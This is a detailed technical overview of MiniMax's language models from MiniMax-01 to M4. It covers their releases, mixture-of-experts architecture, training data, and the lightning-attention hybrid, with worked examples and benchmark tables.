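# MiniMax's language models from MiniMax-01 to M4

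## MiniMax and its sequence of models

MiniMax is an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai that makes large language models and models that generate video, speech, images and music. Yan Junjie founded it in early 2022. He had been a vice president at SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025). The encyclopedia-style article *MiniMax* on systems-analysis.ru lists Yan as chief executive, executive chairman and chief technology officer. The company's shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026.

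MiniMax's early language models, from 2023 and 2024, had names beginning with "abab" and handled conversation and role play. The company kept them proprietary and disclosed little about their design. It built consumer apps around them: Talkie, where users abroad chat with AI characters, and Xingye, a similar app for the Chinese market. Hailuo AI generates images and video. MiniMax's first video model, released in August 2024, produced 720p clips, and a 2025 successor reached 1080p. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over Hailuo in California in September 2025, alleging that users could generate the studios' copyrighted characters from simple text prompts, Caixin Global reported.

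Only seven of the 24 entries between January 2025 and November 2026 in the company's own release list, MiniMax's *Models*, are language models. Yan nevertheless now describes the company as primarily a maker of large models. According to DoNews' *MiniMax发布M4大模型* (2026), a machine-written news brief, Yan said at a partner event on 6 December 2026 that the newest language model, M4, resulted from that change of strategy and from a rebuilding of the company's organisation, technology and infrastructure.

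### The releases

MiniMax usually offers a new model to customers on its own servers first, then publishes the weights the same day or up to a few weeks later. The weights are the learned numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run the model independently. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or parts of words) it can take into account at once.

| Model | Launch | Weights published | Input | Context window (tokens) | Purpose |
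|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | 15 January 2025 | 15 January 2025 | Text; the VL-01 version also takes images | Up to 4 million | Very long inputs, as groundwork for agents |
| M1 | 16 June 2025 | June 2025, with the launch | Text | 1 million | Long step-by-step reasoning |
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | Text | 204,800 | Fast, cheap coding and agent work |
| M2.1 | 22 December 2025 | December 2025 | Text | 204,800 | Coding in more programming languages |
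| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 12 or 13 February 2026 | Text | 196,608 | Coding, web search and office work |
| M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 11 April 2026 | Text | 204,800 | Longer engineering tasks, some of them on the model's own development |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Text, images, video | 1 million | Coding and long agent tasks that mix text and images |
| M3.1 Flash | 19 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 | Text, images, video | 1 million | Everyday agent work at low cost |
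| M4 | 3 December 2026 | Not yet | Text, images, video | 1 million | Flagship for the hardest tasks |

MiniMax's list omits M1 and M4. The company's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, dates the M1 paper to 16 June 2025 (MiniMax). *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, dates M4's announcement to the evening of 3 December (刘, 2026).

The repository for M2.5's weights dates from 12 February, but its licence gives 13 February as the release date, as SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* notes. M2.7 was the first of these models whose weights outside developers had to wait for. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) dates the Hugging Face release to 11 April, more than three weeks after the launch. MiniMax promised M3's weights within ten days and met that deadline. Modular, a cloud company that offered the model from the first day, dates their release to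 11 June in its announcement, *Day Zero* (2026). The weights for M3.1 Flash came out four days after its launch, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

MiniMax has not yet published M4's weights. The company plans to release them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to *MiniMax M4*, an entry in the software directory TrustList. Until then, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis classes M4 as a closed model, as IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reported, although MiniMax compares M4 with open-source models.

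### What a transformer does with a token

All of these models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, using a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens in MiniMax-01 and the M2 series. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (3,072 of them in M2), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

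Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier in the text. In the sentence "Maria sent Chen the report because she had finished it," the vector for "she" holds nothing about Maria until attention mixes in some of Maria's vector.

To do this, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query *q* of the current token with the key *kᵢ* of each token up to that point, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

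aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight *aᵢ*. A token whose key matches the query closely contributes a lot, and most tokens contribute almost nothing. A layer runs several dozen of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and each head learns to detect a different kind of connection between tokens.

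The second step is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Each layer of MiniMax's models has many such networks in parallel, and each token passes through only a few of them. The result goes to the next layer, which repeats the attention and feed-forward steps. M2 has 62 layers and M4 has 68.

In full attention, the model compares every token with every token before it, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A text of 200,000 tokens requires about 20 billion comparisons per head in each layer. A text of a million tokens, five times as long, requires about 500 billion, or 25 times as many. When MiniMax launched M3, it called this quadratic growth the "inherent flaw" of full attention, and much of the engineering in its models is meant to avoid it.

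### The KV cache and the context window

A token never draws on later tokens, so its keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them. The software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The model fills the cache while it processes the input, a stage called prefill. In the next stage, decode, it writes its answer one token at a time and reads the cache for each one.

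The shortcut takes up memory. In the configuration that SemiAnalysis gives for M2.5, each layer stores eight keys and eight values for every token, each consisting of 128 numbers. Over 62 layers, that comes to about 127,000 numbers per token, or a quarter of a megabyte at two bytes per number. A single conversation that filled the 196,608-token context window would therefore need about 50 gigabytes. At a million tokens, the same design would need about 250 gigabytes.

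Besides memory, the other limit on the context window is training, because a model performs badly on texts much longer than those it was trained on. MiniMax trained the M2 series on progressively longer sequences, from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 192,000. Context windows differ slightly within the series because of settings; systems-analysis.ru gives 192K as the base model's native window and 204,800 as the hosted service's limit. MiniMax trained MiniMax-01 on sequences of up to a million tokens, so its four-million-token figure is an extrapolation.

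A large window also does not guarantee that a model uses the text in it well. For MiniMax-01, MiniMax (2025) reported 100% accuracy at four million tokens on the basic "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one sentence planted in a long, unrelated text. This is much easier than tasks such as following how a variable changes across a large program.

### Training, and what an agent is

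Training has two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a very large collection of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The model gains most of its knowledge of language, facts and code this way, but it only continues text and has no particular tendency to answer a question or finish a task.

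MiniMax introduced images at different phases of training in different models. For the VL-01 version of MiniMax-01, the company attached an image encoder to an existing text model and continued training. M3 was trained on text and images together from the first step of pre-training, which is what MiniMax means when it calls M3 and M4 "natively multimodal".

Post-training covers everything that comes afterwards. Developers typically start with examples of good answers, then move on to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. This works best where a computer can check the outcome, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. For M1, MiniMax used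 tasks in mathematics, coding, tool use and software engineering, some of which ran in sandboxes, closed-off environments where the model's code could run safely. Models trained this way often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. MiniMax released two versions of M1, with nominal budgets of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens for that reasoning.

An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the context, and the model then decides on its next step. MiniMax describes this cycle as "plan → act → verify" in the release notes for M2.

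In one of its own demonstrations, MiniMax gave M3 a prize-winning machine-learning paper and asked it to reproduce the experiments. The model ran for nearly 12 hours, saved 18 successive versions of its code and produced 23 figures, and by MiniMax's account it completed the core experiments. The paper, the code and the experiment logs all had to fit into the context window, and M3 had to read the paper's graphs as well as its text. MiniMax picked this single example, so it is little evidence of how often such runs succeed. It does show two demands that agents place on a model's design. Every command and result lengthens the context, and every step requires another call to the model, which takes time and money.

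### From long context to a large flagship

MiniMax started with the first of those pressures. When it released MiniMax-01, it predicted that agents would develop rapidly in 2025 and argued that they would need longer contexts, both to sustain a single agent's memory and to hold the messages that groups of agents exchange. By MiniMax's count, the model's context window was 20 to 32 times as long as those of other leading models. Five months later, M1 kept the same underlying model and added reinforcement learning so that it could use some of the long context for reasoning.

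M2 was much smaller than its predecessors, took only text, and had a context window about a fifth the length of M1's. MiniMax argued that because M2 uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, an agent gets through its cycle faster, and a developer can run more agents at once on the same budget. Three updates of the same size followed at intervals of five to eight weeks. M2.1 improved programming in several languages and, according to MiniMax, gave more detailed and better-structured answers in ordinary conversation. M2.5 extended the training to search and office work. With M2.7, the company began to use the model in its own research, for instance to diagnose failures in training.

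M3 restored the million-token window and added image and video input. M3.1 Flash, like the M2 line, focused on cost. MiniMax said it was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and made agent tasks 70% cheaper. In the same announcement, the company promised a "Pro" model that would focus on capability. The next flagship, released six weeks later, was named M4 and has 2.74 trillion parameters. MiniMax presents it as a model for coding, chip design, finance, 3D modelling and operating a computer, reasoning that larger models can solve harder problems. Two days after the launch, Ryan Lee, the company's head of developer relations, said that M4.1 was already in development, IT之家 reported.

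## Parameters, experts and training data

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them for any one token, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Every generation from MiniMax-01 to M4 uses this design, called a mixture of experts. Each layer has parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, and a token uses only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model takes up, and the number used for each token, called the active parameters, largely determines how much computation it needs.

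### How a token passes through the experts

In each layer, a small component called the gate chooses the experts for a token. MiniMax's technical report *MiniMax-01* (2025) gives the rule as a formula:

hₜ = Σᵢ Softmaxᵢ(TopK(xₜ·W_g)) · FFNᵢ(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token's vector, W_g holds the gate's learned weights, FFNᵢ is expert *i*, and the sum runs over all the experts in the layer. Multiplying xₜ by W_g gives one score per expert. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity. Softmax turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to one, and every other expert gets a weight of zero. The model runs only the chosen experts, multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results.

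MiniMax-01 has 32 experts in each of its 80 layers. A gate in each layer scores the experts for each token and selects the two with the highest scores. If those scores were 2 and 1, the experts' outputs would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The next layer has its own gate and experts, so the token is likely to take a different route there. The gates and experts learn together by predicting the next token, and nobody assigns an expert a subject such as law or chemistry.

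### Balancing the load

Without correction, a gate tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then learn more than the others, which leads the gate to send them even more tokens. Engineers call this routing collapse. It wastes the memory that the rarely used experts occupy and, because the experts are on different chips, overloads some chips while others are idle.

For MiniMax-01, the company added a penalty to the training objective:

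L_aux = α · (1/E) · Σᵢ fᵢ·mᵢ

E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and mᵢ is the average probability that the gate assigns to it. In a layer with four experts and one expert per token, the sum is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.25, if tokens and probabilities are spread evenly. If all tokens go to one expert with full probability, the sum is 1. Training therefore pushes the gate towards an even spread, but only weakly, because MiniMax set the coefficient α to 0.01.

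The company also limited how many tokens each expert could process per batch during training. Any further tokens sent to an expert that has reached its limit skip that expert. This makes training faster, but those tokens are not fully processed.

Chip memory makes the problem worse because it limits how many tokens a group of chips can handle at once, and demand for each expert fluctuates a lot in small batches. An expert may overflow in one group while its copy in another has spare capacity. MiniMax addressed this with a "global router". Before the groups send out their tokens, they exchange counts of how many are waiting for each expert, and the system uses the totals to distribute them. According to *MiniMax-01*, this lowers the share of dropped tokens at the same capacity limit.

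According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, M2's gate uses a sigmoid function instead of softmax. The function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s)), converts each expert's score *s* separately, so scores of 2 and 1 become 0.88 and 0.73. Several experts can therefore be rated highly at once, whereas with softmax one expert can gain weight only if another loses it. MiniMax found that the sigmoid made routing smoother during training. It also gave each expert a learned bias that shifts its score up or down, which allowed the company to cut the balancing penalty sharply. M3 kept both the sigmoid and the bias.

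### The four designs

M1 has the same layout as MiniMax-01 because MiniMax built it on that model, according to M1's model card. M2.5 and M2.7 reuse the design of M2. SemiAnalysis notes that their published files contain about 228.7 billion parameters each, slightly fewer than the 229.9 billion in the technical report. MiniMax gives a rounded total of 428 billion for M3, and the files contain 427.04 billion. The M4 figures come from MiniMax's technical report, and outsiders cannot check them against the model's files until the company publishes the weights.

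| | MiniMax-01, M1 | M2 series | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 456 billion | 229.9 billion | About 428 billion | 2.74 trillion |
| Active parameters | 45.9 billion | 9.8 billion | About 23 billion | 66 billion |
| Active share | 10.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Layers | 80 | 62 | 60 | 68 |
| Routed experts per layer | 32 | 256 | 128 | 384 |
| Routed experts used per token | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 (text tokens) |
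| Shared expert | None | None | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary layers at the start | None | None | 3 | 4 |
| Computation per token, in billions of operations | 92 | 20 | 46 | 132 |
| Weights at 8 bits | 456 GB | 230 GB | 428 GB | 2,740 GB |

A routed expert processes only the tokens that the gate sends to it. A shared expert processes every token, so it can learn what is common to all tokens while the routed experts learn the rest. The first layers of M3 and M4 have no gate, so every token passes through the same feed-forward network, as in a conventional "dense" model.

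The last two rows are estimates. For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so M4 needs roughly 2 × 66 billion operations. This count leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte.

The memory estimate is close for M3. In *MiniMax M3 MXFP4*, a developer who compressed the model gives the size of its 8-bit version as 444 gigabytes, slightly above the estimate because such formats also store scaling factors. The developer's own version stores most of the numbers in 4 bits and takes up 237 gigabytes. Compressing the routed experts was enough to reach this size because they make up about 95% of the weights.

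M2's dimensions suggest that nearly all its parameters are in its experts. Its vectors have 3,072 numbers and its experts are 1,536 wide. If each expert consists of three 3,072-by-1,536 matrices, the usual arrangement, it has about 14 million parameters. With 256 experts in each of 62 layers, the total is 225 billion. The eight experts that a token uses in each layer contain only 7 billion parameters across all layers. Most of the remaining 2.8 billion active parameters belong to attention and to the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

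### What a low active share saves

Computation per token depends mainly on how many parameters are active. M4 has six times as many parameters as MiniMax-01 but needs only about 1.4 times as much computation per token. The saving applies in both training and use.

Using only some experts for each token does not reduce the memory capacity a model needs. Any token may be routed to any expert, so the chips must have access to all of them. MiniMax-01's weights fit on one machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips and leave 184 gigabytes free. M4's weights would fill more than four such machines, not counting the KV cache.

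The effect on memory traffic depends on how many conversations a server handles at once. To write one token for a single user, M4 reads about 66 gigabytes of weights at 8 bits. A busy server writes tokens for many users in the same step, and those tokens need different experts. If M4's gate selected experts evenly and independently, 64 tokens would use about 49% of a layer's routed experts, and 256 tokens would use about 93%. With 256 tokens, the server would read nearly the whole model at every step, but each expert would process fewer than three tokens on average. A dense model would use every weight it read for all 256 tokens. A very sparse model therefore needs a great many simultaneous users to keep its chips computing instead of waiting for data.

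Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts and come back. For MiniMax-01, the company split the tokens into groups so the chips could process one group while exchanging another. It reported that this and related changes halved the time lost to communication in the expert layers. Using a small share of the parameters for each token also doesn't shrink the KV cache, whose size depends on the design of the attention layers.

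### Tests of the design

Two of MiniMax's own experiments support the use of experts. The first, in *MiniMax-01*, compared a dense model of 7 billion parameters with a mixture of experts that had 24 billion in total and 2 billion active, both trained on a trillion tokens. At equal computation, the mixture of experts did clearly better on five benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Comparing the models at equal computation favours the mixture of experts, because it leaves out memory, and that model needs more than three times as much. The design may therefore suit a company with plenty of memory but little computing power better than one in the opposite position.

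The second experiment, for M2, tested whether many small experts work better than a few large ones. MiniMax trained two models on 500 billion tokens each. Both had 17.8 billion total parameters and 2 billion active ones, but one used two of 32 experts for each token, while the other used eight of 128. There are 496 ways to pick two experts out of 32 and about 1.4 trillion ways to pick eight out of 128, so the gate in the second model can choose a much more specific mix for each token.

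| Benchmark | 32 experts, 2 used | The same, with multi-token prediction | 128 experts, 8 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.6 | 21.3 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 29.7 | 30.1 | 32.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.8 | 39.7 | 40.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 27.4 | 27.5 | 27.8 |
| KorBench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 14.1 | 15.0 | 14.8 |

Finer experts gave better results on all five tests, but the margin was wide only in mathematics and programming. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the machine-learning author Raschka takes this as evidence that finer experts can help at a fixed computing budget, though the benefit depends on the task. Differences of half a point, as on MMLU, may well be noise.

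M2 went further in that direction than the experiment, to 256 experts, but MiniMax did not continue that way. M3 has half as many experts as M2, each twice as wide, and uses four. M4 has more experts than any of its predecessors and still uses four. The experiment is weak evidence about these later layouts, because they also include a shared expert and the models are far larger.

### Multi-token prediction

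The middle column of the table shows the effect of another technique, multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module learns to predict the token after the next one. This gives the model more to learn from the same text. M2's training began with one such module. Its errors counted for 0.3 as much as errors on the next token, and MiniMax reduced this to 0.1 late in training. The company reports a consistent improvement, although the MMLU score fell by 0.1 points.

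The modules are more useful once the model is running. In a technique called speculative decoding, they quickly draft the next few tokens, and the main model checks the draft in a single pass, keeping the tokens it would have produced itself. This speeds up generation, because reading the weights once can yield several tokens, and it doesn't change the quality of the output. The gain is somewhat smaller with a mixture of experts, since processing several tokens uses more experts than processing one.

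To draft further ahead, MiniMax expanded the single module to three. It initialised the modules with weights copied from the main model, because randomly initialised ones learned more slowly and temporarily made the main model worse. It trained the modules alone briefly, then together with the main model. Keeping the main model frozen throughout gave poorer drafts. According to Raschka, the original M2 has one module, while M2.5 and M2.7 have three, and users see a speed-up only if the software running the model supports the technique. M3's configuration file lists seven modules.

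### Training data

MiniMax-01 was trained on about 11.4 trillion tokens of academic literature, books, web pages and code. After 7.2 trillion tokens, the engineers noticed abnormal values in the training signal. They attributed these to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and lowered it for the next 3.2 trillion tokens, then reduced it gradually over the last trillion. Training on another 358 billion tokens extended the context window to a million tokens.

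MiniMax used its previous language model, a mixture of experts with 60 billion parameters, to score training documents for qualities such as depth of knowledge and practical helpfulness. High-scoring documents generally produced better models, but removing all the low-scoring ones hurt performance, so the company kept some and adjusted the proportions. It also found that performance dropped considerably when a model trained on low-quality data more than twice, while high-quality data remained useful for up to four passes.

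For M2, the training data grew to 29.2 trillion tokens, with 19.9 trillion in the main phase and 9.3 trillion in a final phase that used better data and longer texts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a mixture in which code, mathematics and science made up much more than their natural share. To get long texts, MiniMax joined code files, used long PDFs and grouped documents on related themes.

M2 was thus trained on about 3,000 tokens per active parameter, against about 250 for MiniMax-01. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations for MiniMax-01 and 1.7 × 10²⁴ for M2, leaving out attention. By this estimate, M2 took little more than half as much computation as MiniMax-01, even though it was trained on two and a half times as much data. Extra training of this kind is worthwhile for a model that will serve many users, because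 the company pays for training once but pays to run the model with every request.

When it launched M3, MiniMax wrote that a rebuilt data pipeline had made it possible to scale its training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens. This describes what the pipeline can supply, and M3 may have been trained on fewer. The figure also covers mixed data, presumably including tokens that represent parts of images, so it is not directly comparable with M2's 29.2 trillion tokens of text.

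### From an attached image encoder to mixed training

VL-01, the version of MiniMax-01 that accepts images, combines an image encoder, an adapter and the finished text model. The encoder cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each into a vector. The adapter converts these vectors into a form that the text model can process alongside its text tokens.

MiniMax trained the encoder from scratch on 37 billion pairs of images and captions, and then on another 1.2 billion at a higher resolution. It learned to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption and different vectors for mismatched pairs. Training the combined system took four stages:

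1. On 80 billion tokens of image descriptions, MiniMax adjusted only the encoder and the adapter, so that the language model could write suitable captions.
2. On 420 billion tokens of instructions involving images, it adjusted all the parameters. It mixed in one part text-only data to 20 parts image data to preserve the model's language skills.
3. It used 44.8 billion tokens built around images from everyday apps, with conversations that resembled real use.
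4. It showed the model 40,000 examples, each with a better and a worse answer, and stopped early to avoid overfitting.

The paper's summary gives a total of 512 billion tokens, although the first three stages alone add up to about 545 billion.

After the text-only M1 and M2, MiniMax returned to images with M3 and mixed them into pre-training from the start. It had tried this on a smaller scale when Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tested M3's new attention design on a 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text and other media with a budget of 3 trillion tokens. MiniMax argues that early mixing lets the model's representations of text and images merge more deeply. It also found "interleaved" data, such as documents with pictures among the paragraphs they illustrate, more important than people commonly assume. MiniMax's announcement does not quantify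 that benefit.

M3 still has a separate encoder, with 32 layers. To save space, it merges each block of two by two squares into one token, and for video it also merges pairs of frames. An image of 2,016 by 2,016 pixels, the size in M3's configuration, would therefore take 5,184 tokens, and about 200 such images would fill the million-token context window. M4 works in broadly the same way, with the output of MiniMax's own image encoder entering the same attention and expert layers as the text.

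### Why MiniMax shrank its model and then enlarged it

MiniMax limited MiniMax-01 to 500 billion parameters so that the model could process a million tokens on a single machine with eight chips and 640 gigabytes of total memory, at 8 bits per parameter. Spreading the model over several machines would have slowed it down. Within that limit and a fixed training budget, the company looked for the combination of total parameters, active parameters and training tokens that would give the fewest prediction errors.

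MiniMax trained small models with 16, 32 and 64 experts and up to 1.2 billion active parameters, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve predicted poorly for a model with 9.3 billion active parameters, so the company devised a new formula with an extra term for the product of model size and training tokens. This led to a model with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. That is about five times the active size at which the first curve predicted poorly, so the choice relied on a good deal of extrapolation.

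For M2, MiniMax prioritized reducing the cost of running agents. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* identifies that cost, in both training and use, as one of two main obstacles, along with the difficulty of the tasks themselves. The company's solution, which it called "mini activations", was to use few active parameters and make up for the small size with extensive agent training. MiniMax also said on M2's model card that the compact form made the model easier to deploy and scale. M2 has half of MiniMax-01's total parameters but about a fifth of its active ones, so the change reduced computation more than memory.

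MiniMax enlarged M4 to handle harder problems, though it acknowledges that its shortage of computing power makes such large models especially hard to train. The company has offered no comparison in which only the size changes. M4 also differs from M3 in its attention design and reinforcement learning, so its benchmark scores cannot be used to isolate the effect of the extra parameters. The shortage of computing power is reflected in M4's proportions, with 6.4 times as many total parameters as M3 but only 2.9 times as many active ones. The growth therefore increased the model's memory needs more than its computation per token, but the chips available to MiniMax are also short of memory.

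## Lightning attention and the return to full attention

Using only a few experts per token reduces the computation in the feed-forward step but not in attention, which in its standard form needs computation that grows with the square of the text's length. When MiniMax measured how its chips divided their time between attention and the experts at 1,024,000 tokens, full attention took 95% of it. *MiniMax-01* reports a figure of under 12% for lightning attention, a form of linear attention that the company chose instead.

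### Regrouping the multiplication

Linear attention relies on the fact that (AB)C and A(BC) are equal when A, B and C are matrices. For one attention head, the queries of all *n* tokens form a matrix Q with *n* rows and *d* columns, and the keys and values form matrices K and V of the same size. Without the softmax, the output of attention is

O = (QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

In the first grouping, the chip compares every query with every key, which gives an *n* × *n* table of scores for a text of *n* tokens, and then adds up the values weighted by those scores. In the second, it multiplies the keys by the values first, which gives a *d* × *d* table however long the text is. For a million tokens, the first grouping produces a trillion scores per head, while the second produces a table of 16,384 entries, since *d* is 128 in MiniMax-01. At that length, the second grouping needs about 7,800 times fewer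 multiplications, which is the ratio of *n* to *d*.

The softmax prevents this shortcut because it applies an exponential to each score, so the chip has to compute the scores individually. Linear attention therefore drops the softmax, and MiniMax's variant normalises the final output instead.

Language models face a second obstacle, the causal mask. A token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the software sets the scores for later tokens to zero:

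O = [(QKᵀ) ⊙ M]V

M contains a one wherever the key's token comes no later than the query's token, and a zero elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means that the chip multiplies the two tables entry by entry, which again requires the individual scores. The model can get the same result by processing the tokens in order and keeping a running summary:

kvₜ = kvₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ  and  oₜᵀ = qₜᵀkvₜ

For each token, the model adds the product of the token's key and value to the summary, then multiplies the summary by the token's query. The work per token stays constant, but each step depends on the one before it, and AI chips are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. *MiniMax-01* suggests that this is why none of the leading open models of the time used linear attention, although researchers had proposed it nine years earlier.

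### How lightning attention works

Lightning attention, which members of MiniMax's team had developed before MiniMax-01, divides the text into blocks of *B* tokens. The company used blocks of 256 in training. For each block, the chip loads the queries, keys and values from its main memory into a small, faster memory and then does three calculations:

1. It compares the tokens within the block directly, with the mask: [(QₜKₜᵀ) ⊙ M]Vₜ.
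2. It multiplies the block's queries by the summary of all earlier blocks: Qₜ·KV.
3. It adds the block's own keys and values to the summary: KV + KₜᵀVₜ.

The block's output is the sum of the first two results. The second calculation needs no mask, because every token in the summary comes before every token in the block.

In the following example, each key has two numbers and each value has one, and the blocks are two tokens long.

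| Token | Block | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 |

After the first block, the summary is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), or (2, 3). Multiplying this summary by token 4's query, (2, 1), gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. Within the second block, token 4's query scores 3 against token 3's key and 2 against its own key. Multiplying these scores by the two tokens' values, 1 and 5, adds 3 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 13, for a total of 20. Comparing token 4's query directly with all four keys gives scores of 2, 1, 3 and 2 and the same output, 4 + 3 + 3 + 10 = 20.

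Token 3 gets 8 from the summary and 3 from itself, for a total of 11. If the model had summarised the whole text as (8, 4) and multiplied that by token 3's query, the result would have been 16. The extra 5 comes from token 4, which token 3 is not allowed to use.

The total computation is O(nd² + nBd), where the first term covers the summary and the second covers the comparisons within blocks. Both terms grow in proportion to the length of the text. At a million tokens, with *d* at 128 and *B* at 256, one head needs about 2,600 times fewer multiplications than if it compared every pair of tokens. These formulas leave out the activation functions and gates in the real layers, as well as a decay that gradually shrinks the contribution of older tokens.

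The saving comes with a loss of detail. In the example, the two numbers (8, 4) are not enough to recover the four original values. Full attention keeps every key and value, so a query can still pick out a single token from far back in the text.

### The hybrid layout

MiniMax ran into this limit in its first experiments. Models that used only lightning attention did about as well as full-attention models on most tests, but were worse at finding a sentence planted in a long text. The company concluded that purely linear models were unsuitable as large language models, so it gave every eighth layer of MiniMax-01 and M1 full attention, for a total of 70 lightning layers and 10 full-attention layers.

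This layout allowed a million tokens to fit on a single machine. In the full-attention layers, eight query heads share each key and value, so each token adds about 20,000 numbers to the KV cache across the ten layers. At two bytes per number, a million tokens take up 41 gigabytes. With full attention in all 80 layers, they would take up 328 gigabytes, but the model's weights leave only 184 gigabytes of the machine's memory free. The summaries in the lightning layers contain about 73 million numbers, regardless of the text's length. Computation in the ten full-attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length, but it is an eighth of what 80 such layers would need.

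MiniMax found that the hybrid worked better in deep models and that shallow ones needed a much larger share of full-attention layers. It lengthened the training texts in three stages, to 128,000, 512,000 and a million tokens. To help the model extrapolate to four million, MiniMax encoded word order in only half of the numbers in each query and key of the full-attention layers.

### MiniMax's tests of the hybrid

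To compare the designs, MiniMax trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and fitted curves to their prediction errors. For a computing budget *C*, the fitted error was 3.7087 × C^(−0.0798) with full attention and 3.4797 × C^(−0.0763) with the hybrid. The hybrid did better at equal budgets, but these formulas imply that its lead narrows as the budget grows, since each tenfold increase in computation lowers the error by 16.8% with full attention and 16.1% with the hybrid. The difference is small and may come from the fitting, but it is some reason for caution in applying the result to a much larger model.

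The company also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 28 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens. Switching seven of every eight layers to lightning attention improved six of eight benchmark scores. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 28.2 to 32.2. Scores fell from 47.3 to 46.0 on a test of general knowledge in Chinese and by 0.3 points on a test of grade-school mathematics.

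A third experiment compared the lightning hybrid with models using sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Both kinds of model had full attention in every eighth layer and trained at similar speeds. At 1 billion parameters, the lightning hybrid scored 95.7 on the planted-sentence test, while the best sliding-window model scored 53.9. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 98.0 and 57.9.

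The hybrid retrieved information better than full attention, which MiniMax called somewhat counterintuitive. It argued that the running summary in a lightning layer has more capacity than the state of a full-attention layer, if full attention is written as a similar step-by-step calculation. That comparison leaves out the KV cache, which full attention rereads for every token, so it doesn't convincingly explain why the hybrid did better.

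MiniMax tested the finished model on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks that include tracing chains of references and combining information from the whole text. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | 4K tokens | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.928 | 0.910 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.916 | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.960 | 0.937 | 0.860 | 0.797 | 0.709 | – |
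| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.965 | 0.952 | 0.938 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.970 | 0.884 | – | – | – | – |

MiniMax-01 matched its competitors on short texts and outperformed them on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. MiniMax also reported much shorter prefill times. It ran its own model and Meta's Llama 3 70B on eight H800 chips and timed the other models through their public APIs. API timings also depend on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, so only the comparison with Llama is of much use for judging the models themselves.

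### What M1 gained from it

With M1, MiniMax applied the same layout to long chains of reasoning, which require a lot of computation with full attention. MiniMax calculated that M1 needs less than half as many operations as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to generate 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as many for 100,000. These counts are theoretical, and the two models also differ in other ways.

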